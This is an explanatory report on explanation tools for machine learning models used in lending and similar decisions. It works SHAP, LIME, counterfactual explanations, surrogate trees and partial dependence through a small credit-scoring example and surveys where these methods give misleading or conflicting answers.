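# Using explanation tools for machine learning models in decisions about people

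## What explanation tools are and who uses them

Explanation tools are methods that give reasons for the output of a machine learning model. For a loan application, a tool might show which facts about the applicant raised the estimated risk of default, or what change in those facts would have led to approval. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use such models in decisions about people, and both those who make the decisions and those affected by them often want to know why a model gave its output.

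In this setting, a model is a rule that turns facts about a case into an estimate. A developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its estimates closely match those outcomes. Each input the model uses is called a feature, and its estimate for a new case is called a prediction.

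Suppose a lender's model has two features: the applicant's debt, and whether she missed a payment in the past year. For someone with debt of £10,000 or less and no missed payment, the predicted chance of default is 5%. Higher debt alone raises it to 15%, a missed payment alone to 10%, and the two together to 30%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so it refuses an applicant with £12,000 of debt and one missed payment, whose predicted chance is 30%. That refusal depends on the lender's choice of a 20% limit as well as on the model, so explaining the model alone cannot fully explain it.

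### Models that people can read and models they cannot

An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow from features to prediction. The lender's model is a decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. It is interpretable because it has only two questions, few enough for a loan officer to memorise. Generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature, are another common type of interpretable model.

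Many models in use are far larger. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported uses of AI, more than any other type of model. Gradient boosting typically adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. A person can read any single tree but cannot follow how all of them combine. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, cites an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes at once. Neural networks are even harder to follow, because the features pass through layers of parameters that interact in non-linear ways. No single parameter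 stands for "debt" or "missed payment", so a lender could publish every parameter without helping an applicant understand the decision.

For these models, a developer can run a separate method after training to produce an account of the model's behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. Some methods, of which SHAP is the best known, give each feature a number for its share in an output. Others, such as LIME, fit a simple model to the complex model's outputs on similar cases. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the output. Someone reading an interpretable model sees what produced the prediction, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can describe it wrongly. The explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what determined the model's output.

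Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, for example that this applicant's 30% came from high debt combined with a missed payment. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example that high debt generally raises the prediction more than a missed payment does. A correct global explanation can still be a poor guide to one person's case. Without the missed payment, this applicant's prediction would have been 15% and the lender would have approved her loan, even though missed payments generally matter less than high debt.

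Official bodies define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, which answers why the model gave that output. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, which answers how. They acknowledge in a footnote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses the two, so that explainability answers how a system reached a decision, and interpretability answers why, and what the decision means to the user. US banking regulators also define explainability by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. A bank that promises "explainability" may therefore be promising something different under the BIS definition than under the US ones. This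 report uses "interpretable" only for a model that a person can follow directly, and "explanation" for any account of why a model gave an output. It uses "explainability" only when describing how others use the term.

Whichever term supervisors use, they will seldom get a clear yes or no about a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that the answer will often be "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on the context and on what the assessor requires.

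### Four kinds of reader

Developers use explanation tools to help repair their models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that detects facial expressions in video of drivers. Its model for detecting raised cheeks turned out to focus on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. An explanation that marks the most influential part of an image can expose this fault. Engineers could easily miss it if they checked only the model's accuracy, because looking at the mouth gives the right answer in most of the training pictures.

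A decision-maker, such as a loan officer or a doctor, must decide whether to follow a model's prediction or override it. She needs an explanation that lets her compare the model's reasons with what she knows herself. For example, if the explanation points to a missed payment, and the loan officer knows that the payment failed because of a fault at the bank, she has a reason to override the prediction.

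The affected person may want to contest the refusal or plan how to get approved, and these aims call for different explanations. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know which facts about her went into the prediction, including any that are false. To plan, she needs only the facts that she can change. For example, if she pays off £2,000 of her debt, the prediction falls from 30% to 10% and the lender approves. An explanation that is ideal for planning could leave out an error that she would have contested.

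Regulators and auditors, including the internal reviewers banks employ under model risk management rules, want to check the model. Data scientists at financial firms told Bhatt and colleagues that every model they deploy must pass an internal audit, and that they would like explanation tools to help test its soundness. One way to test a model is to change its inputs slightly and check for unexpectedly large changes in the output, which are a sign that it is unstable. Auditors care more about how a model treats applicants in general than about any one applicant, which is why Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers.

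*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), an account of a workshop, divides the groups differently, naming end users, regulators and domain experts. "End user" can mean either the officer who works with the model or the applicant affected by the result, and the two rarely want the same explanation.

### Who gets explanations in practice

The interview study that the smile detector comes from is the main early evidence on who reads explanations. Bhatt, Xiang and their co-authors drew on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a company with an author on the paper, led those interviews. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how their organisations had used explanations. About half of this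 second group were research scientists or engineers, and a third were executives.

The paper found that local explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before launch. Its table lists eight selected deployments. The readers were machine learning engineers in five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None of the eight lists the people affected as readers, even though one is a healthcare system that looks for errors in applications to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and explains how to correct them.

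One organisation in the study supplies explanations of credit risk models to financial institutions. Before a model goes live, risk analysts there review Shapley values (SHAP's estimates of how much each feature contributes to the model's output) to check whether the model relies on the features a human would use. Decision-makers can also see the explanations. Customer support staff could in principle use them to answer applicants' questions about decisions. At the time of the interviews, applicants were not shown the explanations as the reasons for the model's output, though the organisation hoped to change that eventually.

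Organisations faced several obstacles in using these tools. Explanations often disagreed with domain experts, whose judgement most organisations implicitly treated as correct, so some organisations had a person check each explanation before anyone else saw it. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited. Counterfactual methods could propose changes that no real person could make, and certain explanations risked leaking private information from the training data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long. When the firm let it finish, the customers it identified were mostly outliers who affected everyone's premium. More fundamentally, organisations had no settled way of deciding what they wanted an explanation for, and one researcher's account suggests that some came to treat explanation as a formality.

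The study gives no percentages, and its sample was not random. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice in the field. Its members are probably more willing than most organisations to explain themselves to the public, so any bias probably makes the gap between engineers and affected people look smaller than it was.

Later surveys are larger, but their questions differ. The Bank of England found that 81% of firms already using AI in 2024 used some explanation method, and over half used three or more. Feature importance was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. The Bank describes feature importance as a general ranking of features, which makes it a global explanation, but none of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying a global method. Practice may have changed in five years. Some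 of the difference may also come from terminology, because Bhatt and colleagues use "feature importance" for scores on a single case, including Shapley values.

These figures measure which methods firms use, not who reads the explanations. A bank whose engineers run SHAP once before launch would count the same as one that sends every refused applicant a list of reasons, so the 81% neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding about who benefits. Having a tool also did not mean that a firm understood its model. In the same survey, 46% of firms that used or planned to use AI reported only a partial understanding of their AI technologies, while 34% claimed a complete one. Firms attributed the gaps largely to models bought from outside suppliers. Yet the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in decisions about people, has to answer for those decisions whether or not it built the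 model.

The successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared in October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in the previous survey, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the set of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. The new survey also showed more clearly where firms' understanding was limited. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems, where most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

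Generative AI, the class of models that produce text, images or code, made up 56% of reported systems in the 2026 survey. Explanations that divide a prediction among a few features fit such systems poorly, and firms have begun to say so. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at roundtables in late 2025 argued that trying to understand how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex models. They wanted more weight on testing and monitoring outcomes. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum of the Bank and the FCA, describe a working group that based its definition of explainability on understanding decisions and whether a system behaves as intended. The shift may be slower in lending and similar decisions than the 56% figure suggests, because the largest share of AI systems is in operations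 and IT, and fewer than one firm in ten expected to let AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, take high-impact steps such as approving customer outcomes.

### Where an explanation can fail

An explanation can go wrong at three points between the model and the decision, and getting one right does not prevent errors at the others.

A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. Suppose the lender replaces its two-question tree with a neural network that also uses postcodes, and a post-hoc method reports debt as the main reason for a refusal when the postcode mattered most. Debt is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, so neither the officer nor the applicant would suspect that the explanation was wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list unfaithful explanations and misleading but plausible ones among the known limits of these tools, and add that there is no universally accepted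 measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

People may misread even a faithful explanation. The credit organisation in the interview study gave explanations such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", and added that age correlated positively with the predicted outcome. An applicant might take this to mean that older people default more, that the organisation has a policy on age, or that she lost 55 points out of 100. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA, in its 2026 review of practice in financial firms, raised the related concern that some firms give consumers technical explanations they cannot understand, or assume without testing that an AI system's output is clear.

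Someone can fully understand a faithful explanation and still not make a better decision. A loan officer who sees a sensible reason beside each prediction may become more willing to follow the model when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. An applicant may understand that she would have been approved with £2,000 less debt, but have no way to pay it off.

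## How the main methods produce an explanation

Explanation methods compute different things, and it is easy to mistake a number from one method for a number from another. The differences show most clearly when all the methods run on one model that is small enough to check by hand. Suppose, then, that a lender gives each applicant a risk score with this formula, which has rounder numbers than the tree in the previous section:

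Risk score = 10 + 20L + 10D + 20LD

L is 1 if the applicant made a late payment in the past year and 0 if she did not. D is 1 if her debt is high and 0 if it is low. The last term multiplies the two, so it adds 20 points only for someone with both a late payment and high debt. Statisticians call this an interaction. The lender refuses anyone who scores 40 or more, which leaves four possible cases:

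| | Low debt (D = 0) | High debt (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment (L = 0) | 10, approved | 20, approved |
| Late payment (L = 1) | 30, approved | 60, refused |

The applicant in this example has a late payment and high debt, so she scores 60 and the lender refuses her. Anyone who can read the formula can see why. Most explanation methods, however, don't use the formula. They send inputs to the model and use only the scores it returns, so they work just as well on a model made of hundreds of decision trees.

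### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, the part of mathematics that studies how a group might divide what its members earn together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of the difference in profit with and without her, taken over every group of colleagues she could join. In an explanation, the features are the employees and the model's score is the profit.

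For feature i in a model with n features, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present, so the right-hand bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added. The left-hand bracket weights that change by the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders.

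A credit model cannot run without some value for debt, so someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest way is to pick a reference applicant, here one with no late payment and low debt, who scores 10. Present features take the refused applicant's values, and absent features take the reference applicant's values. The model then gives 10 with neither feature present, 30 with only the late payment, 20 with only the high debt and 60 with both.

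Two features can be added in two orders. If the late payment comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30, a contribution of 20, and debt then adds 30 more. If debt comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 20, a contribution of 10, and the late payment then adds 40. The averages are 30 for the late payment and 20 for debt, which add up to the difference of 50 between the two applicants. In terms of the formula, each feature gets the points it adds alone plus half of the 20-point interaction. This even split is a rule of the method rather than something found in the model.

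Lundberg and Lee defended the rule with a proof in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP. They considered all explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, and proved that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The numbers plus the starting score must equal the model's output. A feature that is absent must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall. The proof assumes that someone has already chosen v, the score for each set of features, and doesn't show how to choose it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that this choice substantially affects the resulting numbers.

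The credit model needed only four scores, but each extra feature doubles the number. Twenty features require more than a million scores, and thirty require more than a billion. SHAP tools therefore usually estimate the values or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

A tool can estimate Shapley values by sampling the orders in which features are changed. It draws a random order, starts from the reference applicant, switches the features one by one to the refused applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this many times and averages the changes for each feature.

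Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method in Lundberg and Lee's paper, samples sets of features instead and fits a linear formula to the model's scores for those sets. The fitted slopes are the estimated Shapley values. The fit gives the most weight to sets that contain almost none or almost all of the features, and the formula must match the reference score and the applicant's score exactly. For the credit model, the formula therefore starts at 10, and its two slopes must add up to 50. The best fit has slopes of 30 and 20, the same values that averaging gives. These slopes put the two remaining cases at 40 and 30, each 10 points too high, but no other pair that adds up to 50 has a smaller total squared error.

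Tree SHAP works only on decision trees and models built from them. It uses the branches of the trees to calculate SHAP values exactly, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the number of reference cases. This makes it practical for the gradient boosting models that many financial firms use.

Sampled estimates are right on average but vary from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues measured how fast several sampling methods approached the exact values from Tree SHAP on three boosted-tree models. With 10 and 79 features, the fastest was a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled set of features with the set of remaining features. With 280 features, methods that used more of their samples on the features whose contributions varied most were faster, probably because many of the 280 contributed almost nothing. An organisation with a large model should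 therefore check that its estimates have stabilised before sending them to anyone.

Tools also commonly replace the single reference applicant with a sample of past applicants and average over them, so the starting score becomes an average. Some fill in the absent features only from people who resemble the applicant in the features that are present. This can give credit to a feature the model does not use, if it is correlated with one the model does use.

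The applicant learns from 30 and 20 how the method divides the gap between her score and the reference score, but not what would happen if she changed something. With low debt, the model would give her 30 and the lender would approve her. If she instead subtracted debt's 20 points from her 60, she would get 40 and expect another refusal. The calculation also doesn't use the lender's limit, so the values would still be 30 and 20 if the limit were 70.

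### LIME

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests insurers might use complex systems only alongside tools such as LIME and Shapley values, while recognizing the tools' limitations. LIME starts from a different idea than Shapley values do. A complex model may follow an irregular curve over all its possible inputs, but close to one of them it may be nearly a straight line, which people can understand.

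Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. LIME makes up many altered versions of the applicant and gets the model's score for each. It weights these versions so that those most like her count most, and then fits a linear formula to the weighted scores. The slopes of that formula are the explanation. In mathematical form, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

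L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model and π is the weight for closeness. L adds up the weighted squared differences between the scores from f and g. Ω penalizes complexity. In the paper's examples, it caps how many features g may use.

Suppose the neighbourhood consists of the refused applicant and the two cases that differ from her in one feature. Their scores are 60, 20 and 30. The formula −10 + 40L + 30D fits them exactly, because three scores determine its three numbers. LIME therefore gives a slope of 40 for the late payment and 30 for high debt. For the fourth case, the applicant with neither problem, the formula gives −10 but the model gives 10. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation that is faithful near one case may not be faithful elsewhere. Including the fourth case in the neighbourhood would have produced different slopes.

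The slopes add up to 70, although the applicant scores only 50 points more than someone with neither problem. Each slope includes the full 20-point interaction because it measures the change when one problem goes away and the other stays. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and Kernel SHAP fit the same kind of formula, and that LIME's usual choices of weight and penalty do not recover the Shapley values.

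Real applications have more features, and most of them are amounts rather than yes-or-no facts. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed how the standard software handles a table of such data. It divides each feature into four ranges that hold about equal numbers of past cases. To make up a new case, it picks a range at random for each feature and draws a value from it. It then records a 1 for each feature that falls in the same range as the applicant's value and a 0 for each that does not. It fits the linear formula to these ones and zeros. The bandwidth setting controls how quickly a made-up case loses weight as more of its features fall outside the applicant's ranges.

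The output is therefore a statement about ranges, such as "debt between £12,000 and £18,000 adds 15 points". Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, the only facts about an applicant that affect the explanation are the ranges she falls in, so two applicants who share all their ranges get the same explanation even if the model gives them different scores. They also showed that if the underlying model is linear, the explanation's slopes are proportional to the model's, and a feature that the model ignores gets a slope of zero apart from sampling noise.

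LIME can be quick enough to use while a customer waits. Using 5,000 made-up cases, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

If a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the applicant, no linear formula can describe it well there. The tool can measure how well its formula matches the model's scores, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this figure to the user. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) fitted a linear formula to a model's predictions for real credit card customers whose most recent payments were late. The formula accounted for 73% of the variation in those predictions. They recommend reading a formula like this, which describes the trend among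 similar customers, alongside Shapley values, which give the contributions for a single customer.

LIME finds the linear formula that best matches the model near one person. The formula does not describe how the model treats people unlike her, or how her 60 points build up from some starting score. In this example, each slope is the exact effect of changing one feature, because the neighbourhood happens to contain the right cases. With thousands of made-up cases and several features, each slope is an average over the neighbourhood, so the effect of a particular change may differ from it.

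### Counterfactual explanations

A refused loan applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to her score than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling applicants this directly. In their example, the lender would have approved an applicant who earned £30,000 if her income had been £45,000 and everything else about her had been the same.

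To find such a change, a computer searches for an altered applicant x′ who gets the wanted score y′ and is otherwise as close as possible to the real applicant x. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The model f stays fixed. The left-hand term is large when the altered applicant's score is far from the wanted score, and d measures how much she differs from the original applicant. The search raises λ step by step, which puts more weight on reaching the wanted score, until her score is close enough to it.

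The explanation depends heavily on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and then searched for changes that would give five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student could have. The search tended to change grade averages because they vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change counted as small. The researchers then divided the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and added up the results, which also favours changing few features. With this measure, the search left all five students' grade averages unchanged and changed their exam scores.

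The search also changed race to white for the two Black students among the five, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. It did not change race for the three white students, so someone who saw only their explanations might have wrongly concluded that race did not matter. A counterfactual shows some of the facts a result depends on, but it cannot show that any other fact was irrelevant.

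The refused loan applicant would score 20 without the late payment and 30 with low debt, so either change alone would bring approval. Each alters one feature, so a distance that simply counts changes ranks them equally. But the debt is more useful to her if she wants to qualify, because she can pay it off, whereas she can only wait until the late payment is more than a year old. If she wants to contest a wrong record, however, she needs the explanation to mention the late payment. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for such reasons, and they obtain them by starting the search from several random points.

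Unlike the Shapley values and the LIME slopes, the answer depends on the lender's limit. If the lender refused everyone at 25 or above, low debt would no longer be enough, because she would still be at 30. Only removing the late payment would get her approved.

The search changes each feature as if the others would stay the same, but in practice they may change too. For example, an applicant who moves to a better-paid job with a new employer also starts again at zero years with her employer. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that a lender would find it extremely difficult to accurately model how features affect each other, and that people can check their records for errors without such a model.

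The assumption needs more care in medicine. The same paper includes a model of diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage, and one of its explanations is that a patient's risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test were 154.3. This describes how the model would respond to a different number, but it doesn't tell her doctor how to change her insulin level or whether changing it would make diabetes less likely. Likewise, a loan applicant learns what would have changed the lender's decision, but not what would make her more likely to repay or which of her two problems weighed more.

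### Views of the whole model

For a global explanation, a developer or auditor can train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a program that does this with a decision tree. The program first estimates what typical inputs look like. It then generates new inputs, uses the complex model to label them, and adds to the tree whichever question best separates the labels. For each new branch, it generates more inputs that would reach that branch, so that the lower parts of the tree are not based on only a handful of cases.

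A surrogate learns from the model's outputs, not from what happened to real people, so the right test is whether it agrees with the model. In one of Bastani and colleagues' tests, a mediocre model of prostate cancer scored 0.749 against the true outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The surrogate tree described that model well, scoring 0.900 against it.

On the credit model, a tree with two questions reproduces all four scores. Suppose an auditor allows only one question and the four cases are equally common. The best question is whether the applicant has a late payment. The tree gives 15 to people without one, the average of 10 and 20, and 45 to people with one, the average of 30 and 60. Its decisions match the lender's in three of the four cases. It wrongly refuses applicants with a late payment and low debt, whom the model scores at 30. It correctly predicts refusal for the applicant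 with a late payment and high debt, but its explanation gives only the late payment as the reason, even though the model would have approved her if her debt were low.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs but reach them in a different way. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement between the two models' outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement in how they reach them. Researchers usually measure external fidelity. Average fidelity can also hide differences between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found gaps of up to 13.5% between subgroups in how accurately interpretable surrogates matched complex models.

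A larger tree usually matches the model better, but it is harder to read. Bastani and colleagues' tree for diabetes risk had 31 nodes. Its form also depended on the random inputs. When they extracted ten trees for this task, pairs of trees agreed on average at 52% of their corresponding nodes with 2,000 samples per branch, and at 67% with 20,000. A surrogate gives an auditor a simple rule that reproduces most of the model's outputs. She has to check separately whether the model itself follows that rule and whether the rule holds for a particular applicant.

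Partial dependence shows how the model's average output changes with one feature. To calculate it for late payments, an analyst takes every applicant on file, sets L to 0 for all of them, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's scores. She then does the same with L set to 1. For a feature with many possible values she repeats this for each value and plots the averages as a curve. In symbols, the height of the curve at value x is

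(1/N) Σ f(x, cⱼ)

where N is the number of applicants and cⱼ stands for the other features of applicant j.

Because the four cases are equally common, half the applicants have low debt and half have high debt. The average score is 15 with L set to 0 and 45 with L set to 1, so the average effect of a late payment is 30 points. But a late payment adds 20 points for people with low debt and 40 for people with high debt, so the average is not the effect for any applicant.

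Individual conditional expectation curves, or individual curves for short, show this by drawing one line per applicant instead of averaging. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed them in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* and showed how much an average can hide. They trained a gradient boosting model on 1,000 simulated cases in which one feature pushed the outcome strongly up for about half the cases and equally strongly down for the rest. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as if the feature did not matter, but the individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

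The same thing happened with real data, in a model of house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but when Goldstein and colleagues coloured the individual curves by number of rooms, they found that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall with age where they had few.

The average effect of 30 equals the late payment's Shapley value only because the four cases are equally common. If one applicant in ten had high debt, and late payments were equally common among applicants with high and low debt, the average effect would fall to 22. The Shapley value against the same reference applicant would still be 30. Partial dependence changes with the population because it describes the model's behaviour over that population.

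Individual curves show when a feature matters more for some people than for others, though they do not by themselves identify the other feature responsible. Neither kind of curve shows how much each feature contributed to one person's score, or how a late payment affects her real chance of default. Both can also require the model to score people who could not exist, such as someone with a late payment who has never borrowed.

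A surrogate tree can help to find which features a model combines. Hall and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on artificial data with known interactions and random errors in about 15% of the labels. The surrogate tree placed the interacting features on the same branches, one below another. The individual curves moved apart over the same range of values, which confirmed the interactions independently of the tree because the curves came directly from the model.

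## Where the methods give wrong or conflicting answers

SHAP gave the refused applicant 30 points for her late payment and 20 for her debt, while LIME gave her 40 and 30. Both pairs follow correctly from the scoring formula. They also depend on settings that someone chose before running the tools, and a reader cannot tell from the numbers alone what those settings were.

### The comparison behind the numbers

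The Shapley values of 30 and 20 come from comparing her with a reference applicant who had neither problem. Suppose the lender compares her instead with people who also paid late but had low debt. The late payment is now the same on both sides, so it contributes nothing, and debt accounts for the whole rise from 30 to 60. The main reason for the refusal has switched from the late payment to the debt, although the model and the applicant are the same as before. Other references give other answers:

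| Reference | Reference score | Late payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Late payment only | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| High debt only | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Average of all four cases, equally common | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

A defender of SHAP can reply that every row is right because each answers a different question. If an applicant wants to know why she was turned down when a friend with the same late payment got a loan, she needs the second row. That is a good reply as long as the explanation states its reference, but the lender still has to decide which question to answer, without help from the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tried two references for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope of a model's output along a path from the reference to the case. Setting every feature to its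 average generally worked worse than setting each to its minimum, but both were often close to guessing. They concluded that nobody can know the right reference in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

LIME has no reference, but its results depend on the choice of neighbourhood. The slopes of 40 and 30 came from a neighbourhood that left out the applicant with neither problem. If LIME fits all four cases equally, the best formula is 5 + 30L + 20D, which has slopes of 30 and 20 and misses every score by 5 points. The narrow neighbourhood shows what happens if this applicant fixes one of her problems, and the wide one shows the average effect of each problem across all four cases. The new slopes also equal the Shapley values in the first row of the table. An analyst who ran both tools might think that each confirmed the other, but a different setting in either tool would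 have made the results differ.

### Correlated features and people who do not exist

Real features tend to vary together, which causes problems when a tool has to treat one as absent. For example, a simpler model might ignore late payments and give everyone 10 points, plus 40 for high debt. If half of past applicants had both high debt and late payments and the other half had neither, the average score would be 30. The refused applicant, who has both, would score 50.

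To find the late payment's share, SHAP can fill in her debt from past applicants at random. The late payment then gets 0 and debt gets 20, which matches the formula. But half the combinations it scores pair a late payment with low debt, which no applicant has ever had. This does no harm with a formula this simple, but a neural network may give strange scores to combinations that weren't in its training data, and those scores go into the explanation.

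The other option is to fill in the debt only from people who also paid late. All of them have high debt, so the late payment alone appears to raise the score from 30 to 50. SHAP then gives each feature 10 points, so the late payment gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by Merrick and Taly and by Janzing and co-workers, which showed that this version of SHAP can give large values to completely irrelevant features. Its defenders can say that it considers only realistic combinations of features. But its values then depend on the population as well as the model, so an auditor cannot rely on them to find out whether a lender uses a forbidden feature.

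One fix is to score correlated features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring the whole group can succeed. In the example, the explanation would be "debt and payment record together, 20 points". This score is more defensible, but the applicant can no longer tell which of the two mattered.

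*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, extends the problem to retraining. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as total debt and card balance, a lender can train two equally accurate models, one that relies mainly on the first feature and one that relies mainly on the second. When the lender replaces one model with the other, the ranking of these features must either change or be wrong about one of the models. The only alternative is to leave the two features unranked. Proof-checking software has verified the core proof, but not how often real models disagree in this way. The preprint offers a template for disclosing the instability and an ensemble method called DASH, which draws on several models. DASH should give a steadier ranking, but the applicant's refusal came from one particular model, and an explanation based on several may not describe that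 model accurately.

### Small changes, different explanations

If two applicants are almost identical and the model treats them almost identically, one would expect their explanations to match. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested this. For an input x with explanation e(x), they searched for the nearby input x′ that gives the largest value of

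‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

This measure is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input. It has no passing threshold, so it was used to compare methods with each other.

On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave fairly stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Adding slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit also changed some of the explanations dramatically, though the network's confidence barely moved. A barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different map of the important pixels. Methods that work by altering the input, such as LIME, were less stable than those that use the model's gradients.

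LIME's explanations are unstable partly because it draws a new set of made-up cases each time it runs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that the same applicant can therefore get two different explanations on the same day. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which LIME coloured different patches of an image on different runs. Drawing more cases reduces this variation, but it does not help when the explanation changes because the input crossed a boundary between ranges. With the ranges in the standard LIME software, £20 of extra debt can change an applicant's explanation even if her score hardly moves.

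One reply to these findings is mathematical. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast explanations can change as the input changes, for a variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the input. The limit is the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the neighbourhood sampled around the input. The guarantee is therefore weaker for steep models and narrow neighbourhoods, so a user who wants a steadier explanation has to accept one that is less specific to the applicant.

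The other reply is that stability may be the wrong goal. A tool that gave every applicant the same explanation would be perfectly stable but useless. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared methods on models simple enough to show each input's true contribution, and LIME appeared to be the least stable but also the most accurate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves say that whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not depends on how it will be used. A developer looking for faults needs to see the model's erratic behaviour, but someone who wants to understand the phenomenon the model predicts needs an explanation that leaves that behaviour out.

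### When two tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. Differences in the numbers mattered less to them, since 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable.

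Krishna and colleagues created measures based on these complaints. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the features that hold the same position in both lists. The researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants.

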